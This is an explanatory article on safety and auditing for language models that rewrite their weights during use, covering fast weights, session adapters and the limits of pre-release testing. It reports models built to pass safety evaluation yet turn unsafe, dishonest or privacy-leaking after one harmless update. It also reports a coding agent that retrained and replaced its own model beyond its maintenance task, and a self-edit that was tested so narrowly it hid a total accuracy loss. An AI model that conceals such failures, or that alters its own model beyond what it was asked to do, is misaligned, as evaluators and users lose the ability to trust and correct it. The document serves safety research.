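# Safety and auditability of AI models that rewrite their weights during inference

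## What it means for a model to rewrite weights while it runs

Some AI models change part of their weights, the numbers they use to compute answers, while people use them. After a developer trains, tests and releases such a model, it adjusts itself to each document or conversation it reads. By the end of a long session, its weights are no longer exactly the ones the developer tested. Developers build models this way mainly to process long texts with less computation, or to let a model adapt to material unlike its training data. This design makes safety harder to test, because results for the released weights may reveal little about the adjusted ones. It also makes auditing harder, because an investigator who wants to explain a bad answer needs the weights as they were at that moment, and the system may not have kept them.

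A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most of the arithmetic multiplies lists of numbers, called vectors, by tables of numbers, called matrices. The entries in those tables are the weights, or parameters, and even a small model has a few billion. Training sets the weights using an optimiser, which measures the model's error on a stretch of text and calculates the direction to change each weight to reduce that error. This set of directions is called the gradient. The optimiser then moves each weight slightly in its direction. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Inference is the use of the finished model, which takes in text, picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs again. In an ordinary model, the weights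 do not change during inference.

After pretraining, developers give the model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and keep to its intended character. This training changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, so a process that changes weights can change refusals too. Most testers check the model's behaviour with black-box evaluation, in which they send prompts and read the answers without looking at the weights. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count this kind of adversarial prompting among the most widely used ways of probing generative AI for undesirable behaviour.

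In models that update during use, slow weights are the parameters that training sets and that stay unchanged while the model runs. Fast weights are the parameters that the model's own update rule rewrites as it reads. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the idea to proposals in the 1980s for networks whose weights change at two speeds, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, in which one network learned to generate the weight changes of another. In that design, the slow weights act as a fixed program that uses the input to write the fast weights.

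### The matrix state of a linear recurrent layer

Today, fast weights are most commonly used in layers that replace attention, the part of a transformer (the standard language-model design) that retrieves information from earlier text. For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called a key, a value and a query. It stores the key and value, compares the query with every stored key, and returns an average of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The number of stored keys and values grows with the length of the text, and the total computation grows with the square of that length.

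If a designer leaves out the softmax, the function that sharpens the matching scores, the sums can be rearranged so that one fixed-size matrix replaces all the stored pairs. Each new token adds the product of its value and its key to this matrix. Irie and Gershman show that the two calculations give identical outputs, so a transformer without softmax is already a fast-weight model. A layer that works this way is a linear recurrent layer, and the fixed-size memory it carries from token to token is its recurrent state. Text in an ordinary transformer's context also changes the model's behaviour, but the layer keeps a separate entry for each token instead of blending them into a matrix.

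Pure addition has a defect: the matrix only accumulates. Many newer layers use the delta rule, which the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β (v − S_(t−1) k) kᵀ

Here S is the state, k the key and v the value to store. Multiplying the state by a key returns the value the memory holds for that key, so the bracket is the error, or the difference between v and what the memory returns now. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes the rule as replacing the old value bound to the key with a new one.

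A memory with a single row starts empty, with β = 1. It stores the value 1 at the key (1, 0), then the value 0 at the key (0.6, 0.8).

| Write | State afterwards | Reading at (1, 0) | Reading at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 at (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 at (1, 0) again | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.216 |

Before the second write, the memory returned 0.6 at the new key because that key points partly in the same direction as the first. The rule corrected the error of −0.6 by subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the state. The second item is now exactly right, but the write damaged the first, which dropped from 1 to 0.64. Repairing the first item, as in the last row, damages the second.

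The damage equals β times the error times the overlap of the two keys, here 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Perpendicular keys have no overlap, so writing to one doesn't change what is stored under the other. But a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 mutually perpendicular keys, and a long document triggers thousands of writes, so some keys must overlap and some writes will damage other stored items.

Some of this interference comes from taking a single corrective step at a time. The state (1, −0.75) would fit both items in the example exactly. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a layer that solves at every token for the matrix that best fits all the pairs so far, with older pairs counting for less. This takes more arithmetic during use, and it still can't make more items fit than the matrix has room for. In models of up to a billion parameters, the layer predicted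 text better than the delta-rule layers it was compared with, though transformers still recalled details from the context better.

Designers also add a way to forget old entries. Mamba-2, a widely used layer of the additive kind, shrinks the whole state by some factor before each write, and Gated DeltaNet combines this decay with the delta rule. The layer computes the factor from each token. If the factor stayed at 0.99, 37 per cent of an entry would remain after a hundred tokens. A factor of 1 would mean no decay. How long a sentence stays in the memory therefore depends on the tokens that follow it.

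### Gradient steps at inference

Test-time training means taking gradient steps on some of a model's parameters at inference, using the input or data related to it. Mathematically, this overlaps with keeping a running memory. If the loss is half the squared gap between S k and v, its gradient with respect to S is (S k − v) kᵀ, and one step of size β against that gradient is exactly the delta rule. Each DeltaNet layer in a model therefore takes one step of gradient descent for every token it processes.

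The newer designs replace the matrix with something that can learn more. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) treats the recurrent state as the weights of a small neural network inside the layer. At each token, the layer updates this inner network with one gradient step towards returning the token's value when given its key, then runs the query through the updated network. Each inner weight is the sum of a trained starting value, which is a slow weight, and a change that resets to zero at the start of each sequence. Ordinary training sets the starting values, step sizes and decay by backpropagating through the inner updates. At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the ParaTTT models predicted text better than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 models of the same size.

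An inner network with more than one layer is more powerful but slower, because the gradient at each token depends on all the updates before it, so the exact calculation has to go token by token. Earlier systems saved time by calculating a whole block of gradients using the weights from the start of the block. Loo and colleagues instead guess the sequence of gradients and refine the guess over a few parallel passes. They use this approximation when the model reads a prompt and the exact rule when it generates text. The same words could therefore leave slightly different fast weights depending on whether a user pasted them in or the model wrote them, which matters to anyone who later wants to replay a session.

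The inner loss in these layers rewards recalling values from keys. It has no term for refusing a dangerous request or telling the truth, so any protection in the updates must come from the slow weights that steer them.

### Session adapters

Another approach adds new weights to a trained model without changing its architecture, usually through a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. In place of a chosen weight matrix W₀, the model uses W₀ + AB, where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide. Training changes only A and B. A 2,560 by 2,560 matrix has about 6.6 million entries, while an adapter of rank four (A has four columns and B four rows) needs 20,480, or about 0.3 per cent as many. A usually starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

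Developers normally train adapters in advance and then leave them fixed. With a session adapter, the service continues training during a single user's session. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The adapter starts each session at zero. The model answers each message using the base model and the adapter in its current state. The service then takes a training step on the adapter that makes the text of that message more predictable to the model. It trains only on the user's messages, not the model's replies, and each message becomes training data for every later answer in the session. When the session ends, the service discards the adapter.

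A session adapter changes a different part of the model than a matrix state does. The matrix state is a memory that the surrounding slow weights were trained to write and read. The adapter adds to weight matrices that were fixed when safety training ended, and the base model was not trained with these additions.

### Which models carry fast weights

Matrix states are in everyday use. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, its open model Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, arranged in eight groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, so 24 layers carry a matrix state. Each of those 24 has 32 value heads, parallel units that each keep their own state of 128 by 128 numbers. In total, a single conversation has about 12.6 million fast weights, compared with the model's four billion slow ones. Falcon-H1, an open model family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu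 Dhabi, uses Mamba-2-type states alongside attention.

Alibaba is using the design in more of its models. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (PyTorchKR, 2026) described an August preview of the Qwen4 architecture, which combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, which looks back at only part of the earlier text. In early December, Alibaba released the weights of a first smaller Qwen4 model for local use. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), that model uses the same mix of linear and sparse attention, and its licence lets anyone download, modify and sell it.

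These matrices measurably affect what the model writes next. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) experimented on Qwen3.5-9B, whose recurrent layers also keep a short buffer with features of the last few tokens. They wiped the buffer and let the model continue reading. Four tokens later, when new entries had replaced the wiped ones, they repaired either the buffer or the matrix states and compared the model's predictions with those of an undisturbed copy. At the eighth token, the gap was about ten times smaller when they had repaired the matrices than when they had repaired the buffer. The disturbance had spread to the fast weights and persisted there after the wiped entries were replaced.

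The evidence for the other two kinds comes from experiments. Loo and colleagues trained research models, and Feng and colleagues built their own updating chat service around four open-weight models to study its risks.

### Attack success rates and frozen controls

Studies of whether such updates weaken safety mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. This rate depends on what counts as fulfilling a request. Feng and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 1 to 10 and counted a 7 or higher as a success. Because models choose tokens partly at random, a second try can succeed where the first failed, so researchers also report ASR@10, the share of requests that at least one of ten sampled answers fulfils.

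The two figures can differ widely. A model that always fulfils the same tenth of requests and refuses the rest has an ASR of 10 per cent on single answers, and so does a model that fulfils any request one time in ten. On ASR@10, the first model stays at 10 per cent and the second reaches 65 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found signs of this effect in a test with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the randomness of the model's sampling, the average success rate of a single try barely changed until the highest settings, while the chances for individual prompts spread out greatly. They conclude that success rates from different studies can be compared only when the studies define and measure success in the same way. They also point out that most such studies equate safety with refusal, which other researchers increasingly question.

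An updating model's attack success rate (ASR) means little on its own, since the same requests might have succeeded without any updates. It should be compared with the ASR of a frozen control, which is the same model given the same inputs with updating switched off. Feng and colleagues ran each series of user messages through both versions. Each version reads its own earlier replies as part of the conversation, so the replies can diverge. The difference in ASR therefore measures the total effect of switching on updates, including the effect of changed replies.

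A session adapter suits this comparison well because the base model works normally without it. A matrix state is a poor fit because a Gated DeltaNet layer with its updates off would hold an empty matrix and return nothing from earlier text. The control would then be an impaired model rather than a working model with fixed weights.

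## Which changes matter for safety: persistence, scope, size, legibility and reversal

A Gated DeltaNet layer can't work without its matrix state, so the slow weights alone do not describe the model that answers a user. The effective parameters do. They are the slow weights together with everything accumulated from earlier input that determines how the model processes the next input. If θ stands for the slow weights and m_t for what the system has accumulated after t tokens, then

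output = F(θ, m_t, next input)

and the effective parameters are the pair (θ, m_t). Two copies with the same θ and the same m_t must give the same probabilities for the next token, and they must still agree after reading any further text. If they can come apart, m_t is incomplete.

In a Qwen3.5 model, m_t holds the matrix states, the short buffers beside them, and the keys and values that the full-attention layers have stored. In a service with session adapters, it holds the adapter and the conversation so far. If the optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, m_t includes those too, because they affect the next update. A snapshot (a saved copy of the effective parameters at one moment) without them would reproduce the next answer but perhaps not the one after it.

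One objection to this definition is that an ordinary transformer also stores keys and values from earlier text, so its effective parameters change with every word of a chat even though its weights stay fixed. If that counts, every chatbot already changes during use, and models that rewrite their weights seem to pose no new problem. A mathematical result supports this objection.

### A context works like a change of weights

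Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by a small network that processes one token's vector at a time. Let A(x) be the vector that attention passes on for token x alone, and A(C,x) the vector it passes on when a context C comes first. The small network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked for a change to W that would give the same result with the context deleted. Such a change has to satisfy

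(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C,x)

Many matrices do. The smallest, by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W (A(C,x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

This is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, with A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C,x) = (1, 1). The context has added (0, 1), and |A(x)|² is 1. Multiplying the column (0, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding that to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as the context would have done. The new matrix leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to A(x), unchanged.

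Real blocks also pass the attention output around the small network and add it back at the end. Matching that path requires a second change, to a bias vector. With both changes, the result holds for a whole stack of blocks. Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations differed by about a millionth in a ten-layer transformer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to designs without those biases, including Google's Gemma 3. A Gemma 3 model with its weights changed to replace the prompt produced the same tokens as the original did with the prompt, although low-precision arithmetic required a more stable version of the formulas.

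The computer never makes the equivalent weight change. W stays the same in memory, and the effect ends when the context is removed. The change also depends on the query. If a second token y has A(y) = (0, 1) and A(C,y) = (1, 1), the formula gives a different matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). One matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), would work for both tokens, but it would also fix the result for every other query. For example, (1, 1) would have to become (2, 2) under that change. Softmax attention weighs the context separately for each query, so it may give a different result. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recalculated the changes for every token.

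Linear attention applies the same matrix, its recurrent state, to every query. This makes the state closer to an actual change of weights than a context window is, even though both hold the same conversation.

### Moving a text into the weights

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) tested replacing these shifting changes with one fixed change. The researchers ran the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a few examples with and without an instruction, then solved for the single change to each layer that best reproduced the instruction's effect. On adding or multiplying three digits, the altered model matched the prompted one at 100 per cent. On naming a country's capital, the prompted model was 79 per cent accurate, while the altered model, running without the prompt, was 47.6 per cent accurate.

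Recall of invented facts depended more on how the questions were worded. With 16 invented facts stored in its weights, the model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly when the wording matched the questions used to compute the weight change, and 53 per cent when it did not. A developer who tested the model with these facts in its context would have learned little about how it behaved with them in its weights.

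Other systems do this conversion with a second network. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), that network reads a document once and outputs an adapter that lets the main model answer questions about the document without having it in context. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 percentage points better than the base model. A service can store and reuse such adapters, swapping them in for individual requests.

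Five properties separate dangerous changes to a model from harmless ones: how long a change lasts, how many users share it, how much it can alter the model's behavior, whether people can read it, and whether they can undo it. Whether the change alters the weights is the wrong test. A company could put its refund policy in a text file or in an adapter and get similar answers. Only the adapter changes the weights, but a mistake in the policy would mislead customers either way. A text file can also steer a model for years, while a matrix state that counts as a weight change may disappear after ten minutes.

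### How long a change lasts and who shares it

Persistence is how long a change keeps affecting answers after the input that caused it. A matrix state lasts for one conversation at most, and a session adapter for one session. Text memory can outlive both. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory file for Claude Code, the company's coding agent: instructions that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself from users' corrections and preferences. The software loads both into the context at the start of each session, though only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index. The notes remain until the user or the model edits or deletes them, but the software deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the record of the conversation that led to it.

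Scope is how many people receive answers from the changed system. The notes Claude Code writes for itself stay on one machine, but a team can share an instruction file, and an administrator can impose one on every user in an organisation. A bad line in an organisation-wide file would reach all of those users without any change to the weights.

Scope is widest when all users share the same weights and their inputs help retrain them. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described a system that turns billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model into reward signals. It uses these to adjust all the model's weights, producing a new version every five hours. The system retrains the model alongside use rather than updating it during inference, but one customer's behaviour can still affect the model another customer gets. A version may be live for only a few hours, but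 its effects can last much longer because the next version builds on it.

A change to a shared model can happen without anyone planning it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Irregular in which a coding agent given routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, which changed every service that used that model.

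### How far a change can move the model

The size of the change in behaviour is what matters for safety, and the size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to it. The evidence comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, access to their own weights and their graded answers to maths problems. Each model could write code to alter its weights and run the altered version on practice problems, but the software blocked gradients and optimisers.

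The 27-billion-parameter model often failed because it ran out of tokens before finishing its answers. In one session, it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and slightly weakened the difference in two matrices of one layer. The edit changed the overall magnitude of those matrices by 0.6 and 0.1 per cent, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. In another session, the model raised one bias setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer and gained 6.6 points.

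Small edits can also do great damage. The 9-billion-parameter model tried edits that added random noise to its weights, and the one it submitted cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used strong noise to overwrite eight rows of a single matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell from 58.5 per cent to zero. Capping the oversized values in that matrix brought accuracy back to 55 per cent.

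A limit on how far the weights may move therefore does not by itself limit how far behaviour moves, so testers have to measure behaviour directly. A prompt can also change behaviour a lot. Mazzawi and colleagues had a model rewrite sentences from a set that a classifier had rated 90.5 per cent toxic. The rewritten sentences were rated 6.7 per cent toxic with an instruction in the context and 6.2 per cent with the equivalent weight change.

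### Whether people can read it

A change is legible if a person can inspect it and tell what it is likely to do. Text memory is the most legible, since anyone can open Claude Code's notes in an editor. But Anthropic warns that the model treats memory files as context and may not follow them strictly, so someone who reads a file still cannot be sure how the model will behave.

Some text memories are only partly visible. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that users can review may omit details the system can draw on, and the list of sources shown below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Users therefore can't rule out a problem in the memory by checking the summary alone.

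Matrix states and session adapters are tables of numbers that nobody can read directly as text. The self-edits fall somewhere between numbers and text. Each is a short program that names the weights it alters, so an engineer can see exactly what it did but not all the consequences. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the bias that the model raised by 0.5 helps to set the decay factor, so the edit makes the matrix states lose information faster. Testing is needed to show how that affects refusals or an instruction given early in a long conversation. In the sessions, edits were judged by the model's accuracy on maths problems. Fan and colleagues want every model produced this way to be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and confirmed before use.

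### Whether anyone can undo it

Undoing a change can mean going back to an earlier state or removing one item and keeping the rest. Going back is easy with an attention layer, because software can return to an earlier point in a conversation by dropping the keys and values stored after it. A recurrent layer overwrites its state in place, and *Marconi* (2024), which describes a system for reusing saved states, notes that these states cannot be rolled back. *HiState* (2026) explains that to recover an earlier state, a service must have saved a checkpoint at that point or must process the text again, from the last checkpoint before it or from the beginning.

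The delta rule shows why, because two different histories can end in the same state, and no calculation on that state can determine which one occurred. In the earlier example, writing the value 0 at the key (0.6, 0.8) changed the state from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). A memory that already held (0.64, −0.48) returns 0 at that key, so the same write leaves it unchanged.

A service can undo all of a session's updates by deleting the session's adapter. Removing the effect of one message is harder because the service needs a copy of the adapter from before that message and has to repeat all the later updates. If users share the same weights, a company can restore an old version if it kept one, but it then loses everything the model has learned from other users since.

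Fan and colleagues write that engineers could undo a self-edit as they would a commit, a saved change in a software project. That works if someone has kept the original weights. Some edits could also be reversed with arithmetic, for example by subtracting the 0.5 that was added, but capping a value discards the original number. In the first eight sessions in which the software checked an edit on reserved problems before submission, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit five times, leaving the model in use unchanged.

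Deleting text can also take several steps. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove the information, a user must delete the memory, the original chat, and any other copies, such as those in files or connected apps.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | How long it lasts | Who shares it | How far it can move the model | Can people read it? | Can they undo it? |
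|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One conversation | Usually one user | As far as a prompt can | Yes | Yes, by deleting text |
| Text memory file | Until someone edits or deletes it | One user, a team or an organisation | As far as a prompt can | Yes, if the service shows all of it | Yes, if the user finds every source |
| Recurrent state | One conversation, or less with decay | Usually one user | As far as the text it retains can | Not directly | Only with a checkpoint or by rereading the text |
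| Session adapter | One session | One user | No fixed limit unless the service sets one | Not directly | Yes as a whole; one message is hard to remove |
| Weights shared by all users | Can carry over into later versions | Every user | No fixed limit | Not directly | Old versions, if kept; one user's influence is hard to remove |
| Model that edits its own weights (Fan and colleagues) | Until someone replaces the model | Everyone who uses that copy | From a small gain to total failure | The code, but not all its effects | Yes, with the original weights |
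| Agent that retrains its own model (Irregular) | Until someone replaces the model | Every service on that model | No fixed limit | Not directly | Only with the original weights |

An organisation-wide memory file lasts longer and affects more people than a session adapter, so by those two measures it needs closer checking, even though only the adapter changes weights. The file is more legible than the adapter, because an auditor can simply read it.

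These entries describe typical deployments, but engineering decisions can change them. To save computation, services store and reuse the recurrent states for openings that many requests share, so a state can outlast the conversation that produced it and be used in other users' conversations. If a service kept a session adapter and merged it into its main model, the adapter would become part of the weights that everyone shares.

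## Why testing a fixed model does not certify an updating one

Developers test a model before release and use the results to predict how it will behave once people use it. For a model with fixed weights, this reasoning rests on four premises:

1. The system that people use is the system that testers tested.
2. The tests sample the situations in which people will use it.
3. A behaviour that testers found to be absent stays absent until the developer changes the weights.
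4. The developer applies safety measures last, so no later training undoes them.

Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from real use and get no harmful answers. If the model answered one prompt in a thousand harmfully, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than one in a thousand. But the calculation applies only to the model that answered those prompts. If an update changes the rate, the old result puts no limit on the new rate unless something limits the update's effect.

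### The tested system and the system in use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. By the sixth month, its weights differ from those in the first month and from those the evaluators tested, so the evaluation report no longer describes the model in use. The same problem arises within a single conversation if "the system" means the effective parameters, which change as soon as the model reads anything.

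Testers can test the slow weights and the update rule, which never change, but they need to sample whole histories of messages because the model carries updates forward from one message to the next. For a model that treats every message afresh, they only need to sample single messages. With 1,000 possible messages, there are 1,000 single-message tests but 10³⁰ possible histories of ten messages.

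Choosing representative test prompts is difficult even when the model is fixed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that the usual test suites are too narrow and favour difficult or adversarial prompts, so their results may correlate poorly with behaviour in use. It proposes simulating realistic conversations with the new model before release to find new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common they will be.

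An AI agent's safety can depend heavily on its history even when its weights are fixed. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on 400 safety threats after different numbers of routine tasks. The agents were least safe at the start of a session and became safer as they completed more tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration that will be deployed, including retained memory and tool policies.

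Fixed models already have the sampling problem, but updating makes it worse, especially when updates outlast a session. Testers can restart an ordinary chat from the same point as often as they like, whereas a shared model that keeps learning never returns to its starting point. Its changed answers also affect what users type next, which changes the model further.

### How long a test result lasts

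A behaviour that is absent when an updating model is tested can appear later, because ordinary use changes the weights. Only the developer changes a fixed model's weights, and so decides when its test results stop applying. The Oxford essay gives a hypothetical example in which users occasionally object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and those who object usually have a legitimate purpose. A model that learns from user satisfaction could come to treat any objection as a reason to comply, even if nobody attacks it.

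*In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main limit on learning in deployment. A released model has benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals that all refer to one exact set of stored numbers. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing its released file. The results, reviews and approvals would then still refer to the correct file, but a model that has learned something behaves differently from the one the reviewers tested.

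*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites several studies in which a handful of harmless fine-tuning steps (further training of a finished model) removed safety behaviour. A random update would be much less likely to do this. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains, an update in a random direction will almost certainly miss them. In a model with four billion weights, for example, about one four-millionth of a random update's squared length would fall within a given set of 1,000 perpendicular directions. But training updates are not random, and the paper found that real ones systematically violate this prediction. Experiments are needed to find out how often updates remove safety behaviour, because a test of the released weights does not show it.

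### The last-mover advantage

Safety training comes after pretraining, so it can correct habits that the model learned from the internet. In a fixed model, no later training can undo the correction. Safety researchers call this a last-mover advantage. Updates during use remove this advantage, because the model then trains last on text from users, which nobody selected for safety.

Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how learning during use could weaken a model's refusals even if the refusal training itself survives. A model learns to refuse requests that it represents as harmful. If later learning changes what it represents as harm or deception, the same request may no longer trigger the refusal. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data also becomes less useful, since the model can learn that material later from its users.

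A developer could try repeating the safety work after each update. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) considers both current evaluations and safety training based on reinforcement learning too expensive to repeat continually. Repeated tests can also become training data, so the model may learn to pass them. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy of the model and then discarding it, but they still have to pay for the tests.

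Some safety measures still act after every update, such as a classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it. If the classifier reads only the text, it doesn't depend on the model's weights. Chan lists classifiers among the methods that might still work, including some that need less compute and read the model's internal activity. An update could change the internal patterns that these classifiers rely on. Chan says that nobody has yet applied such methods to continual learning and that they are probably not enough on their own.

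The kind of update also affects how much of the advantage a developer loses. Matrix states already update during safety training, while a session adapter starts learning only after safety training has ended.

### Two models that give the same answers

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proved that, in general, no number of questions to the released model can reveal how it will behave after an update.

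They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give for it. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs. Now let V be a set of update examples, L the training loss, θ the weights and α the step size. One gradient step gives

θ⁺ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

The model has post-update robustness for V if, for every step size α ≥ 0, it still produces no forbidden pair after this step. A step of size zero changes nothing, so every robust model is also statically aligned. The question is whether every statically aligned model is also robust.

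A model with two weights shows why testing a fixed model does not certify an updating one. Let the model be f(x) = abx. It takes one training step on the input x = 1 with target 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The models (a, b) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute f(x) = x, so no input can distinguish them. At x = 1, both have an error of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the gradient is −0.1b for a and −0.1a for b. The step therefore adds 0.01b to a and 0.01a to b.

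| Starting weights (a, b) | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.01, 1.01) | about 1.02 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | (100.0001, 1.01) | about 101 |

In the unbalanced model, a is large, so b gets a large gradient, and the model then multiplies the change in b by a. If 101 is a forbidden output, both models pass every test before the update, but the unbalanced one fails after it.

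The definition of robustness is strict because it covers every step size. Even the balanced model would output 101 after a step of size 90.5. But the proof does not depend on steps that large, since for any given step size it constructs a model that fails.

Larger networks can hide a failure on an input that has nothing to do with the update. Suppose one layer, W₁, feeds directly into another, W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, A⁻¹, exactly reverses its effect. Then

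W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁x = W₂W₁x

Replacing a model's layers W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ leaves its outputs unchanged but changes its gradients. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this kind of change to show that the shape of the loss around a model's weights need not indicate how well the model performs on new data.

For example, suppose two models read a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and return x₁. The plain model has hidden units x₁ and x₂ and gives them output weights of 1 and 0. The altered model has hidden units x₁ − 100x₂ and 100x₂ and adds them, so the x₂ terms cancel. Each model is then trained for one step on the input (1, 0), with the same target and step size as before. On the input (1, 1), the plain model's output rises from 1 to about 1.02, while the altered model's output falls to about 0.03. The step raised the weight on the altered model's first hidden unit from 1 to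 1.01, so the two large terms no longer cancel. With 1,000 in place of 100, the output would be about −9. By choosing this number, someone could set the output after training to almost any value.

Bakman and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. For any non-empty O and V, static alignment does not imply post-update robustness, and no black-box evaluation can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. In the proof, the output after one step is a continuous function of a number in A, and for any forbidden answer, some choice of A makes the model give it. The proof assumes that the model has some error on the update examples and excludes a few special alignments between those examples and the forbidden input.

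In the short statement of their second theorem, Bakman and colleagues state that a hidden layer with h units can conceal up to h − 1 forbidden pairs, all of which appear after the same update. A layer of 2,560 units could thus hide 2,559 forbidden answers.

The proofs use squared error, a model that outputs a single number, and an update to only the last two layers. Bakman and colleagues argue that the construction extends to many other losses. Session adapters have a similar weakness before their first update. One of an adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so multiplying the other by 100 doesn't change the model's answers. But under plain gradient descent, it would make the first update change the model 10,000 times as much.

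### Language models built to fail after an update

Bakman and colleagues also tested whether real language models could contain such hidden failures. They made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, two open models with safety training. They trained each version to behave well with its current weights but misbehave after a single gradient step on a small batch of harmless instructions and answers. The researchers then compared the ordinary and fragile versions before and after one such step.

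Another model judged whether each answer to a harmful request was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests not used to train the fragile versions.

| Model | Before update | Same examples as in training | New examples from the same collection | Another instruction collection | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
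| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

The fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one before the update, but after one step on the original examples it answered almost every request unsafely. On two other sets of harmful requests, the fragile models' share of safe answers fell from 93–98 per cent to 43–54 per cent.

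The researchers produced the same kind of failure in honesty and privacy. The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9 to 6.2 per cent after a step on the original examples, while the ordinary version's went from 58.8 to 58.2. The privacy test used facts about invented authors that the models were supposed to have forgotten. Both fragile models revealed none of these facts before the update and all of them after it. The updated models still did well on questions about real authors and world facts, so the update had not simply broken them.

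A step on maths problems did little in these tests, which suggests that the hidden failure depends on the kind of text in the update. However, larger steps on maths problems did trigger the failure. The researchers also built fragile models for a step ten times as large and had a second judge rate their answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). After a step of this size on maths problems, the fragile Llama's average score on AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 4.85. With steps ten times smaller than in the main experiments, the method failed because the models either misbehaved before any update or changed little after it.

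Further harmless training did not reliably repair the damage. The fragile Llama gave safe answers to 95.4 per cent of the AdvBench requests before the first step, 9.4 per cent after one step, and 31.7 per cent after 200 steps on new examples from the original collection.

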